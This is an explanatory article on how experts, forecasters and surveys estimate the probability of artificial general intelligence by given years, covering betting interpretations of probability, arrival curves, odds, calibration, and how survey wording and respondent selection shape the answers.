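# Expert probabilities for the arrival of AGI, and how to read very low near-term estimates

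## What it means to give AGI a probability by a certain year

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, trained forecasters and heads of AI companies regularly estimate how likely it is to exist by a given year, and their estimates for the coming decade range from near-certainty to less than one in a thousand. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result as correct in *Lean verification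 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Forecasts define AGI differently, and the probability depends on the definition. Two probabilities can therefore be compared only when each is given with its definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists definitions that range from systems able to do most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also distinguishes between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when its effects show up in the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

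### A number for something that happens at most once

A probability of AGI by a certain year is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects AGI by then. It can't be measured by repeated trials, as the chance of rolling a seven with two dice can, because nobody can rerun the years 2027 to 2036 and count how often AGI arrives. Philosophers have long linked such numbers to bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic version by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives AGI a 5% probability by the end of 2031 would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives in time, and would sell the same ticket for 5 cents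 or more.

Taken literally, the idea has flaws, two of which matter here. First, a dollar divides into only 100 cents, so prices in cents cannot distinguish a contradiction from eight heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The lowest AGI forecasts are in that range. Second, the event may change the value of the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been worthless. A dollar after AGI might likewise be worth much more or much less to its owner than a dollar now. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

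Even if a probability for AGI is only a person's own expectation, a set of such probabilities can be inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI 3% by the end of 2031, 5% for the years 2032 to 2036, and 6% by the end of 2036. A bettor offers a ticket for each period that pays a dollar if AGI arrives in it. He sells her the first two for 8 cents in total and buys the third from her for 6. If AGI arrives by the end of 2036, she collects a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on another. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. Either way she loses 2 cents. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and a person whose probabilities obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic for chances is safe from it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found 196 who gave an event a lower probability by a later deadline than by an earlier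 one. They removed those answers.

Coherence of this kind is a weak test, though. A person could be coherent while 99.9% sure that some particular sentence rules the universe. Some philosophers add a rule called regularity, which requires a probability above zero for everything possible. Oddly, this rule forbids giving the ruling sentence 0% but allows 99.9%. Something has to connect the probabilities to the world, and in 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed looking at the habit behind a belief. If someone who sees a yellow toadstool tends to conclude that it is unwholesome, Ramsey thought that person's best degree of belief is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. For AGI, this suggests asking how the forecaster arrived at the number and how well the same way of thinking has worked on other questions.

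In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treats a surprising forecast as having a burden of proof. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google starts with a low probability, because there are perhaps millions of startups and nearly all of them fall far short of that. She has to explain what makes hers different. Very low forecasts can need the same kind of explanation. Karnofsky cites a starting estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036, based on little more than how long and how hard people have been trying to build it. A forecaster who accepts that starting point and ends at 0.1% has to explain what lowered the number. Forecasters may also reject the starting point, and much of the disagreement over low estimates is about which one is fair.

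### The arrival curve

The probability of AGI by a certain year is the probability that it arrives in that year or earlier. Giving a probability for every year produces an arrival curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. The curve can never fall, and it need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may give some probability to AGI never arriving. In 2021, Karnofsky gave three points on his curve for AI able to automate essentially all the work that speeds up science and technology. He put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

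People often quote only the median year, where the curve crosses 50%, but this leaves out how likely AGI is in the near term. Suppose two invented forecasters, Mara and Jonas, make their estimates at the end of 2026. Mara thinks today's systems are one breakthrough away from AGI, and that each year the breakthrough has the same 3.4% chance of coming if it hasn't come already. (This kind of yearly chance is called a hazard rate.) Jonas thinks AGI requires four breakthroughs, one after another, each taking about five and a half years on average. Both have a median of 2046.

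| AGI by the end of | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 2036 | 29% | 12% |
| 2041 | 41% | 30% |
| 2046 | 50% | 50% |
| 2056 | 65% | 80% |
| 2066 | 75% | 93% |

Both of them answer "2046", but someone who heard only that year would miss how much they disagree. Their probabilities of AGI within the next five years differ by a factor of eleven. Jonas gives the lower probability for dates before 2046 and the higher one for dates after it. In his forecast, an early arrival requires four quick steps in a row, and a very late one requires several slow steps. Both are unlikely, so his probability is concentrated in between.

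Mara's and Jonas's curves are both gamma distributions, which the best-known surveys also use. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fitted a gamma curve to them. Their main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, the nearest ten years away. The other half named the years at which they would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey didn't ask anyone for a five-year probability, so any five-year figure quoted from such a survey comes from a fitted curve. If a respondent's 10% year is more than five years away, that figure depends heavily on the shape of the gamma family.

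The near end of a curve and its middle can also move in opposite directions. Grace and colleagues found this for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers from 2023 reached a 50% probability earlier than those from the 2016 survey, but reached 10% later. The median alone would have suggested shorter timelines, even though the chance of a very early arrival had, if anything, shrunk.

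A curve ages, too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the pooled curve of researchers surveyed in 2019 about human-level machine intelligence: 1.2% by 2025, 5% by 2030, 18% by 2040 and just under 50% by 2060. Suppose a person held this curve and reached 2025 with no such machine in sight. The 1.2% is gone, and what remains has to be divided by the 98.8% still in play, so the probability by 2030 becomes 3.8/98.8, or about 3.8%. It has dropped from 5% with no news about AI at all, only because some of the time has run out. (There has been plenty of news about AI since, which is a separate reason to redraw the curve.)

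### Odds

Odds show the difference between probabilities of 1% and 0.1% more clearly than percentages, which put them less than one point apart. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 1% is 1 to 99, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Going from 1% to 0.1% cuts the odds by a factor of 999/99, or about 10. Cutting even odds by the same factor gives about 1 to 10, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% is comparable to a fall from 50% to about 9%.

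Probabilities are best compared as odds, because evidence multiplies odds. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before seeing it, times the probability of that evidence if the event is coming divided by its probability if the event is not. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. It would move one person from odds of 1 to 1 (50%) to 1 to 10 (about 9%), and another from 1 to 99 (1%) to 1 to 990 (about 0.1%). Most people would want a solid reason before dropping from 50% to 9%, and a forecaster who lowers 1% to 0.1% because it "feels more like" a tenth of a percent has made an equally large update without such a reason. Getting from even odds to 0.1% takes about three of these ten-to-one findings, each independent of the others.

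### Calibration, and telling likely from unlikely

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 5% of the events to which she gives a 5% probability occur. Calibration applies Ramsey's toadstool test to a whole record of forecasts.

Being well calibrated is a different skill from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones. Suppose a panel considers 100 possible AI milestones, 20 of which will happen by the deadline. A forecaster who gives every milestone 20% is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which milestones to expect. A second forecaster gives 80% to twenty milestones, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other eighty, of which 4 happen. He is equally well calibrated, and his forecasts also separate the likely milestones from the unlikely ones. If he had sorted the milestones the same way but given them 30% and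 0.5%, he would have separated them just as well, but his probabilities would have been far too low. So someone can be right that AGI is one of the less likely milestones in the near term and still underestimate its probability by a factor of ten.

No one has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is a one-time event that has not occurred, and that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. AI researchers know the technology but mostly lack forecasting practice, while trained forecasters have the practice but mostly lack the technical knowledge, and there is no empirical basis for deciding whose estimates should weigh more. Even the eventual outcome will be weak evidence of anyone's calibration. It can still favour one forecaster over another, but by an amount that depends heavily on which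 outcome occurs. If AGI arrives by the end of 2031, Mara will have given that outcome eleven times the probability that Jonas did. If it doesn't, Jonas will have given the outcome 98.6% and Mara 84%, so his probability will have been only about 1.2 times hers.

### Three ways of being low

People arrive at nearly the same low probability in very different ways.

Some experts answer 0%. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* asked researchers how likely AI was to write, within ten years, a history essay that would earn high grades in a college class. The median answer was 85%, and the lowest of the 19 answers was 0%. For matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest, the median was 50% and the lowest of 23 answers was 0%. The published figures are in whole percents, so an answer of 0.3% would appear as 0%. It seems unlikely that many respondents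 meant zero literally. Anyone who did would have to be willing to give away a ticket that paid any sum if the event happened, and no evidence could change their mind, since updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability and zero times anything is zero.

Other forecasts give only an upper limit. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, breaks AGI into many necessary steps and estimates their joint probability. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and according to the essay, even an unmistakable superhuman AGI would not count if it were too expensive. A reader could therefore accept the estimate and still expect extremely capable AI by 2043. "Under 1%" also covers both 0.9% and 0.001%, which differ by a factor of 900.

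Some sceptics deliberately argue for a specific figure, such as less than one in a thousand for AGI by the end of 2032, on the ground that current systems learn far too slowly and inefficiently. This is the hardest low answer to defend, because they have to justify it against 1% as well as against 50%. They have to do so by argument, since the absence of AGI by the end of 2032 would hardly support 0.1% over 1%. Someone who said 0.1% would have given that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and someone who said 1% would have given it 99%, which favours the lower estimate by a factor of 1.009.

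## Who has been asked, and what they answered

Estimates as low as one in a thousand come from individuals. Surveys and panels usually report a group's median or average, and the lowest such figures for a deadline a few years off are around 1%. Most are much higher. The groups also disagree by decades. In spring 2026, one survey put the midpoint for AGI at 2032 and another at 2050, although they ran in overlapping weeks and staff of the same institute worked on both.

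### AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to 549 people who worked on AI or its philosophy, and 170 replied. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The pooled medians were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. No such machine existed by the end of 2022, which is consistent with a 10% estimate. The makeup of the sample is a bigger concern, because the largest group of respondents had attended conferences on AGI and probably already took the prospect seriously.

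Three larger surveys followed in 2016, 2022 and 2023, all called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Anyone who recently published at certain leading AI venues can receive an invitation, whatever they think of AGI. In 2016, 352 people answered, and their pooled forecast was a 10% probability of HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2025 and 50% by 2061. In 2022 there were 738 respondents, and the dates were 2029 and 2060. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the dates moved forward to 2027 and 2047.

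The midpoint moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by thirteen between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two. The larger shift probably reflects researchers changing their minds, not a change in who answered. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues.

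The forecasts moved earlier between the two surveys, but unevenly. The surveys shared 32 questions about narrower tasks, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. The date by which HLMI was given a 10% chance of arriving moved two years earlier. Most of the movement was in the later half of the curve, where a year of news about chatbots is arguably least informative.

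Other participants in 2023 were asked about FAOL, the automation of every occupation. Their pooled forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 50% by 2164 in the previous survey. FAOL sounds like nearly the same achievement as HLMI, so much of the gap of almost seventy years between their 50% dates may come from the wording. People can therefore quote the same survey for a low near-term probability, using FAOL (below 10% until 2037), or for a higher one, using HLMI (10% by 2027).

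Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated at the same rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This method assumes no acceleration, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

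These answers may not represent the field. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 15% of the 18,459 authors with working email addresses responded. AI Impacts had first offered $50 to about a thousand authors and nothing to another thousand, and after comparing the response rates it decided to pay everyone. Payment helps because it draws in people who wouldn't answer questions about AGI for fun, but those who respond may still differ from those who don't. For example, if half of all authors expect HLMI soon and half expect it late, and 20% of the first group but only 10% of the second respond, the overall response rate is 15%, but two thirds of the answers come from people who expect HLMI soon.

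Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded at only 69% of the average rate. Checks like this rely on public information such as citation counts, so they can't show whether the people who didn't answer had different expectations about HLMI from those who did.

Researchers' technical knowledge may not determine when they expect HLMI. In all three surveys, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected it significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Both groups publish at the same venues and presumably read the same papers.

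People who argue for long timelines often cite a different survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

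The survey question specified a method but no year, so the answers are not date forecasts. A researcher who expects a new idea in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could answer "very unlikely", and so could one who expects AGI in 2150. Estimating when AGI will arrive also requires the probability that some other approach succeeds in time. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2035. If she thinks another approach would have a 30% chance of producing it by then should scaling fail, her total is 37%. If she puts that chance at 1%, her total is 11%, and the survey result is consistent with both totals.

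### Trained forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, for four months in 2022. The organisers designed it to reward accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median estimate for 2030 was 1% among superforecasters, 3% among all experts, and 9% among experts whose field was AI.

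Only five AI experts answered, so their median of 9% is the answer of the one person in the middle. That makes it weak evidence of a large disagreement between AI experts and forecasters, even though 9% is almost ten times the forecasters' 1% in odds. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the 1% is often quoted without that date.

Forecasters with strong track records disagree about when AGI will arrive. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, asked 43 of them. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports their answer as 12% by 2043 and 40% by 2070, with no definition of AGI. Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members also have strong records, gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years in 2022. Grace and colleagues list a 2023 Samotsvety forecast with a median year of 2043, which implies a 50% chance by then, compared with the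 superforecasters' 12%.

Membership may explain part of the difference. Some of Samotsvety's forecasters were closely involved in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, and the group was concerned enough about this to calculate separate figures for forecasters without such close involvement. Superforecasters outside such circles, though, earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within months or a few years, and a reward for accuracy gives little incentive when the answer may come in 2043. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had.

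On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that, in February 2026, the median forecast of about 1,800 participants was February 2028 for "weakly general" AI and July 2033 for "general" AI. The weaker milestone is a short list of tests that includes a mathematics exam and an old video game, while the stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so the date for general AI moved about eight years earlier and then about two years later. Participants choose which questions to answer, so those who keep returning to this one are probably not typical even of forecasters.

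### A standing panel

A survey taken once says little about how a group's views develop. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people again and again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first full report, lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too. The economists are a useful addition because LEAP's definition of AGI depends on costs and on what different occupations involve, which AI researchers don't usually study. (Another survey, from 2025 and 2026, set economists beside AI professionals, policy specialists and superforecasters, but its subject was AI's economic effects, and people can forecast those without having any date for AGI in mind.)

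The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the LEAP survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count. The panelists were forecasting whether and when more than half of LEAP's panel would agree that such a system exists.

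The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Reports of this result tend to shorten it to "experts expect AGI by 2050". But that year assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave a 20% probability that it won't. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough unconditional figures:

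- 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039
- 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050
- 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

The year in which AGI becomes more likely than not therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly.

These figures are only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three hypothetical experts might give probabilities of 100%, 80% and 50% that AGI arrives before 2100, and probabilities of 5%, 60% and 25% that, if it does, it arrives by 2039. The two medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 5%, 48% and 12.5%, with a median of 12.5%. If the first and third experts swapped their conditional probabilities, the median would be 25%. The institute could calculate the exact median by multiplying each person's two answers first.

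The quartiles put an upper limit on the probability of AGI in the next five years, but almost no lower limit. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and the probability reaches 20% by the end of 2039, it is about 8% by the end of 2031. Jonas, the invented forecaster who thinks AGI requires four breakthroughs, gives 22% by the end of 2039 but only 1.4% by the end of 2031. Both forecasts are compatible with the LEAP experts' answers about 2039, yet their probabilities for the end of 2031 differ by a factor of almost six.

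Multiplying the answers from the panel's superforecasters gives a probability of about 40% by 2047, while Good Judgment's superforecasters did not reach 40% until 2070. The two groups were made up of different people and may have had different definitions in mind, so the gap is only weak evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds. It is, however, a good reason not to quote either figure as what superforecasters in general believe.

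### People close to the technology or its dangers

The most recent of these surveys, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from 111 practitioners in American national security between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most were current or former US government employees. Their median best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032.

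The survey found that 80% of respondents expect such systems by 2035, but this doesn't mean that the group gives AGI an 80% probability by then. If every respondent had given AGI exactly a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, the survey would have reported that 100% expected it by then.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite the AI Futures Project, a group known for its short timelines, and the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. LEAP's superforecasters, whose median was 2047, were further from the survey's dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also advised on the security survey, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper, so inexperience with such questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The definitions differ, since the security survey set no limit on cost and didn't require a product on the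 market. The respondents differ at least as much. The organisers invited 350 people through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and they acknowledge that this may have over-represented those who consider AI an important policy issue. They paid respondents $150, which would have reduced that problem only among the people they invited.

Selection was stronger still at a small meeting in February 2026 for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to publish their forecasts for AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50% chance was 2033, and among the 48 who also answered an optional question, the median year for a 25% chance was 2030. This milestone includes manual work, which several attendees said had made their dates later. People who think AGI is a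 century away have little reason to build a career on its dangers, and are even less likely to be invited to such a meeting. The attendees have probably thought about the question more than any other group here, but their answers can't show how many people have thought about it just as hard and lost interest.

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates, seldom with a probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In July 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI about a 50% chance by 2030. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg claims superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, is "in sight", a claim that would be hard to disprove. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies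 published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. It says, also without giving a year, that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

People inside the companies see new models before anyone else, which helps them forecast the next two or three years. They also have money and reputations at stake. One security official who answered the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accused companies of manipulating the definition of AGI to attract investment. These incentives don't show that the forecasts are wrong, and Todd found company leaders only a little too optimistic about the same 18 months. In their statement, the employees also ask the US government to help develop ways to slow the technology down, which is an unusual way to promote a product, though a warning about a product's power can also advertise it.

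Investors have similar reasons to expect a lot. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes the yearly *State of AI Report*, and in October 2026 its last prediction for the next twelve months was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI. The report's predictions are usually better defined. It grades them each year, and of the previous year's ten it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Lee contrasts "AGI 2027" with the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose date of 2028 is for a stated and narrower milestone, AI that can take over the coding at an AI company.

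### The answers side by side

The table leaves out the AAAI survey because it had no question about when AGI will arrive, and statements by company leaders because they are individual opinions. The LEAP figures are the approximate products calculated above.

| Exercise and date | Who answered | Milestone | Nearest figure | 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in AI and its philosophy | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 10% by 2022 | 2040 |
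| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 AI authors | HLMI | 10% by 2025 | 2061 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 AI authors | HLMI | 10% by 2029 | 2060 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1,714 AI authors | HLMI | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 774 AI authors | FAOL | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030 | – |
| XPT, 2022 | All experts | Bostrom affirms AGI | 3% by 2030 | – |
| XPT, 2022 | 5 AI experts | Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% by 2030 | – |
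| Samotsvety, 2022 | Forecasting group | AGI | 32% within 20 years | – |
| Good Judgment, undated | 43 superforecasters | AGI, no definition given | 12% by 2043 | after 2070 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | About 1,800 participants | "General" AI, including robotics | – | 2033 |
| Safety leaders' meeting, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Over 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy | 25% by 2030 | 2033 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Experts | Non-physical work, with a cost limit | about 20% by 2039 | about 2057 |
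| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Non-physical work, with a cost limit | about 40% by 2047 | after 2047 |
| National security survey, April–July 2026 | 111 US practitioners | Human level in all domains | – | 2032 |

Of the exercises in the table, including those from 2026, only the XPT asked for a probability by a fixed year less than ten years away. It did so in 2022, so the 1% that people quote as the superforecasters' view of AGI by 2030 is more than four years old.

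Among the 2026 results, the early dates come from Metaculus and from people who work on security or AI risk, and the late ones from LEAP's broader panel. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of such forecasts, concludes that every group of experts has its own weaknesses. It places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion, but considers none of the forecasts reliable enough to rule it in or out. The early dates might be explained by people who follow the technology closely noticing progress first, or equally well by people who already expect AGI soon choosing to work on it. Testing which explanation is right would require asking people for their forecasts before they chose their careers, then checking which of them went to work on AI.

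Few superforecasters chose their occupation because of AI, so their forecasts offer a partial check on the experts'. In 2022 they gave AGI by 2030 one third of the probability that experts did. In 2026 their median year for AGI, assuming it comes this century, was three years earlier than the experts'. The two questions define AGI differently and cover different periods. Still, the 2026 result makes it harder to attribute short timelines only to people with a stake in AI.

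## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Surveys disagree partly because they ask different questions. The clearest evidence comes from the 2023 ESPAI, whose organisers randomly assigned respondents to different wordings. Random groups of several hundred people should hold much the same views, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the wording.

### Tasks or occupations

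HLMI requires machines to outdo people at every task, and FAOL at every occupation. In both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should need little more to do every occupation. Yet the pooled 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 one.

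The forecasts reach 10% only ten years apart, in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, but the proportional gap is nearly as large as at 50%. Counted from 2023, FAOL was 3.5 times as far away as HLMI at 10% and 3.9 times as far at 50%.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes this. One candidate is the questions that came first. Before respondents reached FAOL, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go, and dated that too. HLMI respondents did none of this. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate has a concrete reason to choose a late date for all jobs. (The largest group of these write-in answers was in computing and mathematics, which is close to the respondents' own work.)

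The warm-up questions probably aren't the whole explanation, because even single occupations got late dates. In the pooled forecasts, HLMI arrives before machines can replace surgeons or AI researchers. That order is nearly impossible under the survey's definitions, since a machine that does every task better than people also does the surgeon's tasks better. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of more than a list of tasks, such as being responsible for a patient.

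Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their FAOL answers could allow for wars or economic collapse. On average, respondents gave HLMI an 18% chance within ten years and FAOL 6%. The possibility of disruption probably explains little of that gap. To explain all of it, respondents would have had to put the chance of a disruption within the decade at about two thirds, even if they thought one would stop automation completely.

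"Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, so respondents may also have overlooked the instruction to set adoption aside. Sarma and colleagues, specialists writing a review, describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher hurrying through a survey that took about 16 minutes could have misread the question in the same way.

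Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation of labor (FAOL). He recommends publishing a single combined figure, because two figures let readers choose whichever suits them. The drawback is that no respondent was asked for a combined forecast.

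### A fixed year or a fixed probability

The second experiment changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half named years for fixed probabilities. Both kinds of answer are points on the same arrival curve, so the two forms should give the same curve.

Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years away when they asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and 17 years away when they asked how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047, 24 years away, combines the two. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

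Adamczewski's reanalysis gives the answers as respondents typed them, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until 10% | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% | 50 | 100 |

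(The 40 years in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier survey. The organisers kept it so that results would stay comparable.)

Asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities doubles the median estimate of the time until a 10% chance of HLMI, and does the same for a 50% chance. With fixed years, the median answers were 10% at ten years and 50% at forty. With fixed probabilities, they were five years for a 10% chance and twenty for a 50% chance.

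The wording also affects forecasts about ordinary jobs. Respondents asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Among those asked for the year by which the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier, so the median answer to the first question would have been among the most cautious answers to the second.

One possible explanation is that a list of 10, 20 and 40 years suggests which span is worth considering, so people spread their probability across it. The other form may have the opposite effect, because it presupposes that the chance will reach 90% at some point. Most people answer a question as asked, although respondents could write "never" and some did.

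Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers. The blended estimate of 24 years would be right only if the two forms' errors cancelled out, and both could be too early or both too late. The survey's narrower tasks offer a partial test, since respondents also estimated dates for these in both forms and some have since become feasible. But a form that did better on folding laundry or writing songs might still do worse on HLMI.

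Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same. Grace explains in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that the early rounds showed how sensitive the answers were to wording, so the team kept every variant and left the questions almost unchanged. We can therefore check the thirteen-year shift in HLMI forecasts between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, even the form of the question that yields later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, whichever form is closer to the truth.

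### When the median answer is 0%

The table shows that the median respondent, asked in October 2023 for the probability of FAOL within ten years, answered 0%. At least half of the AI researchers who answered this question therefore gave full automation by 2033 no chance, which seems to support the sceptics' view.

About half of the experts gave a probability above 0%, so it is inaccurate to say that experts give it no chance. Because the average across all answers was 6%, those above 0% must have averaged about 12%. At least 15% of all respondents gave 10% or more. For HLMI over the same ten years, the median was 10% and the average was 18%. At least 15% of the respondents to that question gave 0%, and at least 15% gave 50% or more.

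Respondents who answered 0% also probably didn't mean exactly zero. They typed their numbers into a text box, so they could have entered 0.1%, but few people bother with decimals in a long survey. The median rose to 2% at twenty years and 10% at fifty. Someone who gave those same answers, 0%, 2% and 10%, is unlikely to think FAOL is impossible until 2033 and possible afterwards. They more likely meant that the chance was too small to bother estimating, which could be one in 200 or one in a million.

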